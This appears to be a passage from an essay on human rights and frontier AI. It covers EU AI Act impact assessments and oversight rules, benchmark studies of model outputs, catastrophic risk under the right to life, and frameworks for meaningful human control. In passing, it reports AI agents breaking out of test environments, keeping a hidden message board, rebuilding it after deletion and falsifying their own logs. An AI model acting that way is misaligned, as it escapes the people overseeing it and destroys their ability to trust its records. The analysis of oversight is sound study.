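The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, which regulates products on sale, and updates the information when it goes out of date. A July 2026 amendment, published on the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, lets deployers refer to or copy relevant parts of a data protection assessment. The obligation applies from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

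The article is less demanding than HUDERIA. It does not itself require a deployer to rank the risks, consult the people affected or consider doing without the system. A diligent deployer could do all of that within the six headings, but the form can also be filled in with little effort. Still, the deployer has to complete the assessment, and a regulator receives the answers.

Article 27 also makes deployers depend on companies further up the supply chain. The employment office can describe its own procedures, but it relies on the vendor for information about the risks, and the vendor relies on the model's developer. In similar cases, a deployer may use an assessment the provider has already carried out.

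The EU's fundamental rights agency, FRA (2025), found that many people working in high-risk AI do not know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically. The study drew on only 38 interviews in five countries, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*, but it included suppliers and experts as well as users. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the civil society group ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, takes deployers through the process in five phases. However, it is mainly for public bodies, and a frontier developer has a different problem because it does not know in advance where its model will be used.

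### Choosing scenarios for a model with many uses

One way around this is to assess the model in hypothetical settings. Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, propose a "what-if" analysis that starts with broad scenarios and divides them into narrower ones. Law enforcement, for instance, divides into facial recognition, predictive policing and the evaluation of evidence. For each narrow scenario, the assessor considers both whether the use could break a legal obligation and whether it could damage a fundamental right, since a lawful use may still damage rights.

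General-purpose models with systemic risk need the widest set of scenarios, because they can be used in every setting where a specialised high-risk system would be, and in others. Nobody can work through all of these scenarios, so a developer would have to choose the branches where the most severe harms are plausible and follow them down to a task it can test, such as ranking otherwise identical CVs with and without a three-year gap. Ferrigno and colleagues offer a conceptual framework but have not yet turned it into a working procedure, so a developer can't use it to decide when it has examined enough branches.

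### Testing what a model writes

*Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) works through one case in detail, using a three-stage method based on the UN Guiding Principles. The evaluator selects a task through which a model could affect someone's rights, designs measurements of how often and how badly the model goes wrong, and interprets the results for each right. The measurements cover scale, scope and likelihood. The evaluator waits until the last stage to consider whether anyone can repair the harm, because that depends on the organisation using the model.

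The researchers chose headline writing in political journalism, which some newsrooms already use language models for. Many people read only the headline. The 14 test articles, each from a different news outlet, covered Donald Trump's false claim in a September 2024 debate that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating residents' pets. The researchers gave each article to five models, with 12 differently worded instructions. The models, all since superseded, were Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick.

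The test for the right of access to information was whether each headline corrected the claim. Overall, 53.3% of the headlines clearly called it false, 28.2% discredited it less directly, and 18.5% left it uncorrected. Claude had the lowest share of uncorrected headlines, at 13.8%, and Llama had the highest, at 24.8%.

Raman and colleagues also counted how often the uncorrected headlines named the targeted group, since these could stir up hostility towards it. Claude did worst, mentioning ethnicity in 72.8% of its uncorrected headlines, against 51.9% for GPT-4o. They conclude that Claude's failures were fewer but wider in scope. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because these percentages cover only uncorrected headlines. Claude left 13.8% of its headlines uncorrected, so about 10% of all its headlines were both uncorrected and named the group. GPT-4o's uncorrected share lay between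 Claude's and Llama's, which puts its equivalent figure between 7% and 13%. Either model could therefore be worse on this overall share, which is the measure that matters to Haitians in Springfield.

The measurements are also fairly rough. Two of the researchers labelled 120 headlines by hand, and a keyword program sorted the rest. The program agreed with the human labels about 79% of the time, so gaps of a few points between models mean little. One published example of an uncorrected headline is about a mayor managing a growing Haitian population and does not repeat the claim about pets.

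For freedom of thought, the researchers measured whether a model changed the political slant of the original headline. The slant became stronger in 3.0% of cases and reversed in 0.2%. All five models mentioned ethnicity more often than the journalists had. Although large shifts in slant were rare, the researchers rated the likelihood of harm to freedom of thought as high because they gave weight to the frequent, subtle changes in emphasis. Someone else could rate the likelihood as low based on the same numbers. Raman and colleagues accept that metrics alone do not establish a risk to human rights, and warn that companies might use a framework like theirs for public relations.

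### Testing what a model knows about human rights law

The HumRightsBench pilot, by Thais and colleagues, tests whether a model can reason about human rights law. All its scenarios concern the right to water. In one, thousands of residents of an informal settlement depend on a few communal taps that often run dry, while the government spends its money on industrial projects.

The model answers two multiple-choice questions about what kind of violation has occurred and a third about which legal rule applies. It then ranks several rules by authority and relevance, and proposes remedies. The researchers ran the questions repeatedly on four models in May 2026, with these results:

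| Share of answers correct | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3 | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of violation, first question | 52.0% | 47.3% | 54.0% | 39.4% |
| Type of violation, second question | 67.5% | 59.5% | 71.0% | 51.9% |
| Choosing the rule | 71.5% | 77.4% | 76.5% | 49.4% |
| Ranking the rules | 22.5% | 18.0% | 24.0% | 2.5% |
| Proposing remedies | 55.0% | 52.0% | 63.0% | 53.1% |
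| Overall | 53.7% | 50.8% | 57.7% | 33.9% |

(Qwen's overall score is lower than the average of its five task scores, probably because one of its runs lacked the multiple-choice answers and counted as wrong.)

The low ranking scores partly reflect a strict pass mark, and Thais and colleagues concede that the task hardly tests whether a model can apply a rule to facts. The remedy scores are the least reliable. Software compared each answer with a reference text, using a threshold based on two people's ratings of 40 answers. The two raters agreed barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.02, where 1 is perfect agreement). Three of the scenarios had no expert ratings.

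The most useful result is that the three leading models chose the right rule more often than they recognised what had gone wrong. If a company has a model write its impact assessments, the draft might cite the correct treaty article but miss the violation.

A high score on this benchmark is very weak evidence of whether a model harms anyone. A model could answer every question correctly and still mark down the mother who applied to the supermarket, just as a lawyer can know discrimination law and still discriminate. The headline test comes closer to measuring actual harm because it examines work that a newsroom might publish. But it didn't measure what readers came to believe, and an editor might have fixed the worst headlines before publication.

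A model's output leads to injury only through a deployer's decision or a reader's reaction, and neither test measures that step. A bad result on a realistic task is therefore a good reason to investigate that use and perhaps restrict it. Good results are mainly useful for comparing the model with another model, or with an earlier version, on the same task. To learn about actual harm, a developer also needs complaints, incident reports and conversations with the people affected.

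### From a rate to a number of people

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users who each have ten conversations a week, and one conversation in a million leads to a grave harm, such as a serious self-inflicted injury. Those 12 billion conversations would lead to 12,000 grave harms a week, or more than 600,000 a year. The developer could still truthfully report that 99.9999% of conversations were free of this harm. Raman and colleagues make the general point that an unlikely harm can still be a substantial risk if the task is common enough.

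The average also doesn't show who is harmed. If all 12,000 cases fall among 1.2 million users who were already in crisis, the rate for that group is one conversation in a thousand, and 1% of the group could be harmed each week. HUDERIA calls this a group's level of exposure, which is a reason to estimate rates separately for vulnerable users.

Rates this low are also very hard to measure before release. If a developer runs 10,000 test conversations and sees no grave harm, the usual statistical rule (three divided by the number of trials) gives 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about three in 10,000. At this chatbot's volume, that could still mean up to 3.6 million cases a week. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million realistic conversations with no grave harm. The developer can do better by concentrating its tests on people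 in crisis, among whom the harm is more common, and by monitoring after release.

The developer should fix a grave harm before a minor one, even if the grave harm is much rarer. If the same chatbot gives a wrong shop opening time in one conversation in a thousand, that makes 12 million errors a week, a thousand times the number of grave harm cases. The injuries still come first, for the same reason that the harm to the teenagers came before the airline refunds.

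The 12,000 cases alone are not enough reason to withdraw the chatbot. Some of those people might have come to harm without it, and it may have talked others out of hurting themselves. Both possibilities matter when deciding whether to offer the product at all, but they are a poor reason to leave a known fault in place when the developer could fix it and keep the benefits.

### Whether rights can be put on a scale

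Someone who takes human rights seriously may object to scoring a model's effects on them. At the 1993 World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna, states declared all human rights indivisible and interdependent, so no right is supposed to rank below another. Rating the harm to one right "medium" and to another "high" seems to rank them. It may also tempt a company to treat a violation as something it can offset elsewhere. Some harms, such as humiliation or the slow loss of a minority's language, are hard to measure, so a scoring system is likely to undercount them.

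Ranking harms only sets the order in which to address them, and does not trade one right for another. An emergency nurse who sees a stroke patient before someone with a broken wrist has not decided that the second patient has less of a right to treatment. Because the ranking applies to particular harms, the same right can be at the top of the list in one case and near the bottom in another.

This reply answers the worry about priorities, but assessors also have to weigh benefits against risks, and some rights against others. HUDERIA's zero questions are meant to help a team judge whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks, but the people who benefit are often not the people at risk. Faster screening helps the employment office but harms the mother it rejects. As a partial safeguard, HUDERIA also has the team consider whether the use is incompatible with human rights, whatever its benefits.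 Rights can also conflict, as when a chatbot's answer about a named person gives a user access to information but intrudes on that person's privacy. Ferrigno and colleagues would settle such conflicts by proportionality, the legal test of whether a restriction on a right is justified by what it achieves, and would allow for exceptions as circumstances change. Applying that test requires reasons that a court could examine, which a score out of five does not provide.

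If a team scores harms by multiplying severity by probability, each rated from one to five, a very unlikely death and a near-certain nuisance both score five. Ranking irreversible harms first, whatever their score, avoids this and fits the idea of rights better. This rule is cruder than the formula, but the formula adds little real precision when the ratings are guesses.

Ranking harms can still turn into trading them off against each other if the developer never reaches the end of its list. A company that fixes its ten worst problems every quarter, and finds ten new ones each time, has in effect decided to let the eleventh keep harming people. The developer can prevent this by giving the lower-ranked harms a responsible person and a deadline in the mitigation plan too.

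## Whether human rights cover catastrophic risks from AI

When lawyers apply human rights to AI, they usually focus on privacy, discrimination and free expression. But engineered pandemics, attacks on power grids and AI systems that nobody can switch off could all kill people, and article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to life. If that article obliges governments to act against such dangers before they cause harm, governments already have a legal duty to regulate frontier developers.

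### The argument from the right to life

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. States must protect people's lives against reasonably foreseeable threats.
2. That duty covers threats that private companies create.
3. Some risks from frontier AI are reasonably foreseeable threats to life.
4. So states must regulate frontier developers to reduce those risks.

The first premise comes from General Comment 36, a 2018 interpretation of article 6 by the UN Human Rights Committee, the experts who monitor the covenant. It extends the duty to protect life to "reasonably foreseeable threats" that can result in death. A state may breach this duty even if nobody dies, so the duty applies before a catastrophe happens. Under the comment, states should also plan for man-made disasters, such as radioactive accidents and massive cyberattacks that disrupt essential services.

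The second premise is also fairly secure. The comment requires laws or other measures against foreseeable threats from private actors as well as from the state, as Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) explains. The standard is due diligence, so a state must take reasonable measures that do not burden it disproportionately, but does not have to guarantee that nothing goes wrong. The Committee also applies this standard when companies' activities foreseeably endanger people abroad. However, the United States has long denied that the covenant protects people outside its territory, which is where most victims of a global AI disaster would live.

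Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, reached a similar conclusion in an open letter of 14 September 2026. According to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), he wrote that the few states hosting the leading companies have "a particular obligation" to make those companies act responsibly. He wants those states to require reports of serious incidents, verify what the models can do and make human rights due diligence mandatory. Türk can't issue binding rulings, so his letter states what he expects, but it rests on a treaty the United States has ratified.

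Most of the dispute is about the third premise. A government can hardly call a danger unforeseeable when the people creating it have publicly warned of it. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The evidence also includes security incidents. OpenAI breached Hugging Face, and Gizmodo reports that Anthropic's Claude escaped its test environments and gained access to the live systems of three organisations.

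These facts make some threats more foreseeable than others. If AI agents have already broken into several companies during tests, an intrusion that shuts down a hospital is plainly foreseeable. When Türk spoke of an existential risk, his office listed harms of roughly this size, namely disruption to services, communications and democratic systems (Farge, *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*). Human extinction requires several further steps that nobody has observed, so the same incidents are much weaker evidence for it.

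Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, try to extend the duty to the risk of extinction anyway. They rely on the precautionary principle. Under this principle, which comes mainly from environmental law, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay preventing harm that could be serious or irreversible. They argue that it is a general principle of international law and that it shapes what the right to life requires of states. They concede that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content and that experts agree only that the risk of extinction is above zero.

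A risk above zero is too low a threshold by itself, because almost any technology would meet it, and so might a decision to delay AI that could have cured diseases. Precaution works better as a rule that applies once there is a credible way for the harm to happen, when the remaining uncertainty no longer excuses inaction. Under that rule, the argument that human rights cover catastrophic risks from AI is strong for large cyberattacks and help with weapons, and weaker but still arguable for a permanent loss of control.

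### What climate law can and cannot supply

Climate change is the obvious precedent, since it also involves private companies, harm across borders and victims who may not be born yet. A record of the UN Human Rights Committee's debate on General Comment 36 shows that the drafters added a reference to climate change caused by "public and private actors".

Two later rulings go further. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of older women complained that weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heat. The European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had violated their right to private and family life, partly because it had not set a carbon budget or an equivalent limit on its emissions. The court did not decide whether Switzerland had also violated the right to life, but it said that a state's duties under the two rights are largely similar. In 2025 the International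 Court of Justice, the UN's main court, advised in a non-binding opinion that binding international law requires states to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. The court said that due diligence includes regulating companies and taking a precautionary approach.

AI differs most from these cases in how uncertain the probability of harm is. The judges in the climate cases could rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries governments approve line by line. There is no comparable consensus on the risks of AI. Governments do regulate unlikely disasters, and nuclear regulators plan for accidents that they expect less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. But engineers can estimate that frequency from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, and nobody has such data for an AI system that resists control.

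The missing probability makes a large difference. A one-in-10,000 chance each year of an event that kills 80 million people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year, and a government that ignored a known cause of 8,000 deaths a year would clearly be failing in its duty. If the chance is a thousand times smaller, the expected toll is eight deaths a year. A state that doesn't know which figure is closer can't yet say how much regulation the risk justifies, but it can be expected to find out. Incident reporting and independent testing are therefore easier to defend as legal duties than a ban.

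The lack of an identifiable victim is a problem for enforcement more than for the duty itself. In the Swiss case, the court let only the association proceed. It rejected the complaints of four individual women because they had not shown that they were affected intensely enough. Before an AI catastrophe, almost everyone is exposed to roughly the same degree, so individual complaints would probably fail for the same reason. In 2022 the Human Rights Committee found that Australia had violated the rights of Torres Strait Islanders to their homes and culture, but not their right to life, partly because there were still 10 to 15 years in which to protect them from rising seas. A government that hosts frontier developers can't count on having 10 to 15 years to protect people from an AI catastrophe.

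Enforcement is weak in the two countries that Türk identifies as being at the forefront of AI, the United States and China. The United States has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Committee, and China has not ratified the covenant. Druzin and colleagues' appeal to precaution as a general principle of law would help, because general principles bind every state, but only if other lawyers accept that precaution is one.

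On causation, the European Court asked whether reasonable measures had a real prospect of reducing the harm, not whether Swiss emissions cuts would have prevented the heat. It also rejected the argument that one country's share of emissions is too small to matter. That reasoning suits emissions, because every tonne avoided reduces warming a little. An AI catastrophe might need only one reckless developer, in which case careful regulation elsewhere could achieve nothing. But a handful of companies in two or three countries train the most capable models, so a state that hosts several of them controls a much larger share of the risk than Switzerland does of global emissions.

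An extinction event would kill about eight billion people who are alive now, and their right to life is enough for the argument, so people not yet born add little to it. Druzin and colleagues quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as its extinction. Human rights law has little bearing on that loss, because a right belongs to someone, and a person who never exists is not deprived of anything. Climate law, by contrast, is concerned with future people who will exist and will inherit a hotter planet. Anyone who thinks extinction is far worse than the death of nearly everyone needs a reason from outside human rights law.

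### Whether catastrophe displaces present harms

Many human rights advocates object to this emphasis on disaster. The dispute dates back at least to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and collected over 30,000 signatures. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the reaction as an emerging "identity-based conflict" between people most concerned about AI's existing effects and those most concerned about its future risks. When company leaders began to warn of extinction, Amnesty International (2023) pointed out that their companies had created the technology and could prevent its harms, and told them to start with human rights due diligence.

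The objection is serious. Legislators have limited time, and after passing an AI safety law they may feel that they have dealt with AI. The American state laws target catastrophic risk, so the mother whom the supermarket's software marked down could be rejected for every job she sought without any of those laws applying. Her injury is certain, unlike the forecast catastrophe. People with injuries like hers also tend to have little influence, while those who forecast catastrophes often run or advise large companies. Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives* argues that talk of existential risk shifted the debate away from real-world harm and mirrored the industry's narrative.

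Domino and Weedon describe how this happens. Companies publish lists that classify AI risks to organise their own work, but everyone else also learns from them which risks count. Words such as "mitigations" and "safeguards" then draw attention to technical fixes and the company's exposure. Anthropic published a severity scale for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) after the US government restricted its models in June. That scale doesn't cover harms such as a woman being unable to find out why software rejected her.

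It is harder to show that concern about catastrophe causes the neglect. Legislators who passed a narrow statute might have left out discrimination anyway, since companies lobby against discrimination rules too. The EU regulates both kinds of risk in a single act. Incident reports, outside access to models and legal liability would help job applicants as well as potential victims of cyberattacks. But the two concerns compete for a regulator's staff and budget, because specialists in containing AI agents are rarely also specialists in hiring bias.

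Some human rights groups also take catastrophic risks from AI seriously. In *Existential risk or tool for inclusive prosperity?* (2023), the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) placed AI alongside climate change as a possible existential threat. Its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, for the 2026 dialogue, lists loss of control among the dangers. In *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the digital rights group Fight for the Future distrusts the companies' motives but believes them about the danger, and wants regulation that covers past and future harm.

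The most developed attempt to hold the two concerns together is *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance*, an open letter of October 2026. It came from MAP-AI, a project that a research centre at National Law University Delhi runs with the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a coalition that promotes free expression and privacy in the technology industry. The letter welcomes the warnings from company leaders and staff but insists that they should reinforce, and not displace, attention to harms that researchers have documented for years, such as biased outputs, exploited data workers and surveillance. Association for Progressive Communications' *MAP-AI Open Letter* sets out its three recommendations:

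- Governments should base their AI rules and their cooperation on international human rights law. Leading developers should commit to the UN Guiding Principles, the OECD's standards for multinational companies and GNI's own principles, or apply them more fully.
- Urgency should not shut people out. Governments should make AI law through open, democratic processes in which people from outside the companies take a large part.
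- Governments and others should build several connected initiatives on existing institutions, instead of one comprehensive treaty and a single global regulator.

People who expect a catastrophe within a few years will find the second recommendation the hardest to accept, because open processes are slow. The letter's answer is that outsiders guard against both industry capture and government abuse. The hasty US order against Anthropic's models in June supports the point about government abuse.

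### A moratorium, and four other letters

Other rights groups want to stop frontier development altogether. On 29 September 2026 a coalition of more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for an immediate global moratorium (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces the statement, in which the coalition asks governments to halt the development, financing and sale of frontier models and to start negotiating a binding agreement. It also asks companies to stop work and cooperate with regulators, and investors to pause their funding.

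The moratorium would last until five conditions were met:

- Independent assessors certify advanced models before release, including the means of containing them and shutting them down.
- Companies disclose what they spend on development and on safety, along with serious incidents and failed tests.
- The law requires human rights and environmental due diligence, with civil and criminal liability for companies and executives.
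- Governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, such as self-improvement that could outrun containment.
- Governments strictly control AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

The list covers the concerns of both camps, and the statement mentions mass fraud and lost entry-level jobs alongside extinction. The statement's weak point is its definition of frontier AI, which covers any advanced or autonomous model with the potential to cause "severe or widespread harm". It does not use legislators' computing threshold, so a developer could dispute whether the halt applied to its models. The right to life does not by itself require a moratorium, because states can choose how to protect life. The economic and social covenant also recognises everyone's right to benefit from scientific progress. Supporters of a moratorium would have to show that milder measures could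 not control the danger.

Developers' own employees have asked for less than the coalition, which wants AI development slowed now. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, they ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Fortune (2026). They argue that no company or country can slow down alone, but they do not ask for a pause, as The Decoder notes in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They want the tools built in case they are needed.

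*Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares this statement with the MAP-AI letter and two letters about independent evaluators. Pielemeier directs GNI, so one of the four documents is partly his organisation's own.

| Letter | Date | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | 1,386 employees of frontier developers |
| *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* | September 2026 | More than 200 academics, evaluators and civil society representatives |
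| *Trust Needs Evidence* | October 2026 | 141 academics, civil society leaders, company staff and officials |
| *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance* | October 2026 | 84 academics, civil society groups and technical experts, mostly from outside the West |

All four letters respond at least partly to the speed of AI development and treat independent oversight as essential. Three also call for shared standards. Yet the organisers worked separately at almost the same time, and relatively few people signed more than one letter. Pielemeier takes this as a sign of poor coordination. Some of the separation was by design, because only employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which excluded outsiders who agreed with it. The letters' different priorities are better evidence of a real division. The employees want time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight, while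 the MAP-AI signatories also want a say in how governments use that time.

### Whether rights can set technical limits

Some people who accept all of this still doubt that human rights help engineers much. The right to life does not specify how many failed containment tests should stop a release, or how much help with a virus is too much. Chatham House, a London policy institute, replies that human rights offer "clarity and specificity", international acceptance and ways to hold people to account. This is true compared with the ethical principles that companies write for themselves, which no court has ever interpreted, but less convincing compared with an aircraft safety standard.

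The Swiss case suggests a more modest role for courts. The European Court required Switzerland to set a limit on carbon emissions by a proper method, show that it was keeping to the limit, and update it with the best available evidence, but did not choose the limit itself. A court could ask the same of a government that hosts frontier developers without knowing anything about containment tests. It could also ask why a regulator still relied on a computing threshold that its own experts had told it to change.

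## What human oversight means

International forums ask frontier developers to respect human rights and keep AI under human oversight. People use "human oversight" to mean at least four different arrangements, and a company can have one without the others.

### Four things called oversight

A supermarket manager who reads the mother's application before the software's rejection goes out is overseeing a single decision. Someone who tracks how many mothers the software rejects each month, and who can withdraw the software, is overseeing a deployed system. The manager may find each rejection defensible and still miss that mothers do worse, because the pattern shows only in the monthly figures. But good monthly figures don't help an applicant whose file contains a mistake.

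People can also oversee a developer's own training and internal use of its models. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in internal training and tests, where no customer's safeguards could have caught them. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using, but they built a new one within days of the tests restarting.

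This kind of oversight gets harder as models do more of the research. Specialists study "scalable oversight", which means using limited human attention to supervise systems that may outperform people. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier developer using such methods in production, and no literature on how people could keep up with the volume of code and experiments that AI produces.

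Finally, outsiders can oversee the developer. In a White House accord of 29 September 2026, technology companies agreed to external assessment and to oversight by an independent committee of each company's board. Vellante (2026), in *The AI control gap*, points out that the accord creates no public authority with guaranteed access or the power to penalise anyone. Rosenbacke and colleagues go further, saying that at most developers an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. That fairly describes the independent evaluators whom developers have invited in, but it is too strong for governments, since the US government made Anthropic suspend access to its newest models in June.

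A developer could therefore pass an outside assessment even if nobody reads its agents' logs. A developer that watches its own agents closely could still sell its model to a supermarket where nobody reads the model's rejections.

### In the loop, on the loop and in command

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a human *in the loop* from a human *on the loop* by what happens if the person does nothing. A system with a human in the loop cannot produce a decision without that person, while a system with a human on the loop carries on by default, though the person can step in. For example, a manager is in the loop if a rejection waits for her approval, and on the loop if it goes out after 24 hours unless she objects.

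Someone on the loop can intervene in real time, review decisions afterwards or set limits in advance. A self-driving car's emergency brake acts too fast for anyone to correct it, but people can adjust its sensitivity. Baum and Laux count this as human involvement as long as people can see how the system behaves and revise the limits.

A human *in command* decides whether, when and how to use the system. The European Commission's expert group on AI used the phrase this way in its 2019 ethics guidelines. At the supermarket, the human in command is the director who bought the software.

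All three phrases describe a person's position, but someone can hold that position without the time, knowledge or authority to use it. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* makes this point about systems that work far faster and at a far larger scale than humans can.

### What an overseer must be able to do under Article 14

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Its aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

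- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

Remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, has an extra rule. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can cause serious harm.

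*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that Article 14 requires only that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. Regulators will find this ability hard to verify, because an override button is poor evidence that anyone would press it in time. The article also concerns systems in use, so a developer could help its customers meet all its requirements and still have no oversight of its own training runs.

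### Three accounts of effective oversight

The idea of "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for it, called tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. Good results alone don't prove that it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background, which worked until it was given a picture of a husky in snow. A hiring model that identifies good cashiers by their unbroken employment records may have the same fault.

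Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. If the engineers know the system's limits but think the customer is responsible, and the customer accepts responsibility but overestimates the system, nobody is in control. No one has to watch each decision, so a designer who set the limits months earlier can be the person in control.

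Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the individual overseer, whose main job they take to be reducing risk. An effective overseer has four things:

- *Causal power:* she can change what the system does, or at least its effects. A broken stop button gives her only a "pseudo-option".
- *Epistemic access:* she knows enough about the risk and how to avert it.
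- *Self-control:* she can choose an action and carry it through, which exhaustion or boredom may prevent.
- *Fitting intentions:* she wants to reduce the risk.

They argue that the first three together make a person morally responsible. A company therefore cannot fairly blame an overseer it never gave enough power or information.

Rosenbacke and colleagues focus more on organisations. They argue that control requires an identifiable person who can notice that something is seriously wrong, contest the decision, halt the system and undo what it did, and who will face consequences for failing to act. If a decision is irreversible, that person must be able to prevent it. They distinguish technical control (whether anyone can stop the system) from institutional control (whether someone has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it). As evidence, they want a named person,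 a date, a measurable number, and either a stop that someone has used or tested or an admission that nobody has. They concede that no theory shows their proposals will work. Three of them also develop tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in the answer.

| | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Sterz and colleagues | Rosenbacke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in control | At least one person, anywhere in design or use | The person assigned to oversee the system | A named person with authority to act |
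| Knowledge | What the system can do and how it affects people | The risk and how to avert it | Enough to detect a serious problem in time |
| Power | The system responds to human reasons | The overseer can change the system or its effects | The person can stop the system and reverse the decision |
| Motive | Awareness that others may hold them responsible | A wish to reduce the risk | Something to lose by not acting |

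The accounts differ most over motive. An outsider can check more easily whether an overseer's job is at stake than whether she means well, which favours Rosenbacke and colleagues' account. But penalties can make overseers timid. Sterz and colleagues warn that a person who must file a report after each override may stop overriding. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients.

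### A clerk with 400 approvals a day

A clerk at an employment office approves 400 of a model's recommendations in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each if he takes no breaks. He is in the loop, since no recommendation takes effect until he approves it.

Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, the reviewer has causal power but not enough knowledge to use it well. Rosenbacke and colleagues' test gives a similar result, because he can stop any decision but can hardly tell which ones to stop. If his manager counts closed cases, he also has more to lose by overriding the model than by approving a bad rejection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore makes it a design principle that overriding the model should not harm a reviewer's career.

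The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, would treat the clerk's decisions as automated. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a decision as in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. The deployer should presume this is happening when operators rely heavily on recommendations.

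The system could fare better under the standard of meaningful human control, because it could count as under control if it responds to the right reasons and its designer understands it and accepts responsibility. The clerk's approval would then contribute almost nothing, and it would do harm if the designer had tested the model less carefully because the clerk was there.

The office could send him only the 40 most doubtful cases, which would give him 12 minutes for each. Someone would still have to check a random sample of the other 360, because the program that picks the doubtful cases may misjudge the same cases as the model.

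### An agent working overnight

A recruiter sets up an AI agent that reads new applications at two every morning and emails a rejection to anyone below a certain score. She changes jobs in the spring, and the agent keeps sending rejections.

While she was there, the arrangement might have qualified as meaningful human control, since she understood the agent and answered for it. After she leaves, there may be nobody who satisfies the tracing condition. Tracking can also fail. If the supermarket decides in June to welcome people returning from career breaks, the agent will keep applying the old policy. Rosenbacke and colleagues explain that an agent stores the instruction but not the purpose behind it. They cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved, though they call the figure rough because a vendor of control tools commissioned the survey.

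Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, oversight depends heavily on timing. A new owner who reads the log at nine has no causal power over a rejection email sent at two. She would have that power if the agent only drafted the rejections and she sent them herself. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how often to ask for approval as an unresolved problem. People approve mechanically when an agent asks too often, but if it asks too rarely, the request may come after an irreversible step. People must also be able to withdraw permission while the agent is working, so a single consent screen at the start is not enough.

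Rosenbacke and colleagues would give every agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs and an expiry date. A separate system would log the agent's activity, which is sensible because the agents in the OpenAI case falsified their own records. With these limits, nobody has to stay awake to supervise the agents if irreversible actions are held until morning. But an agent that can do serious damage within minutes needs an automatic stop or a person on duty.

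### A safety lead who can only object

In the third case, the head of safety at a frontier developer sees every test result and can send the board a written objection to a release, but she cannot delay the release.

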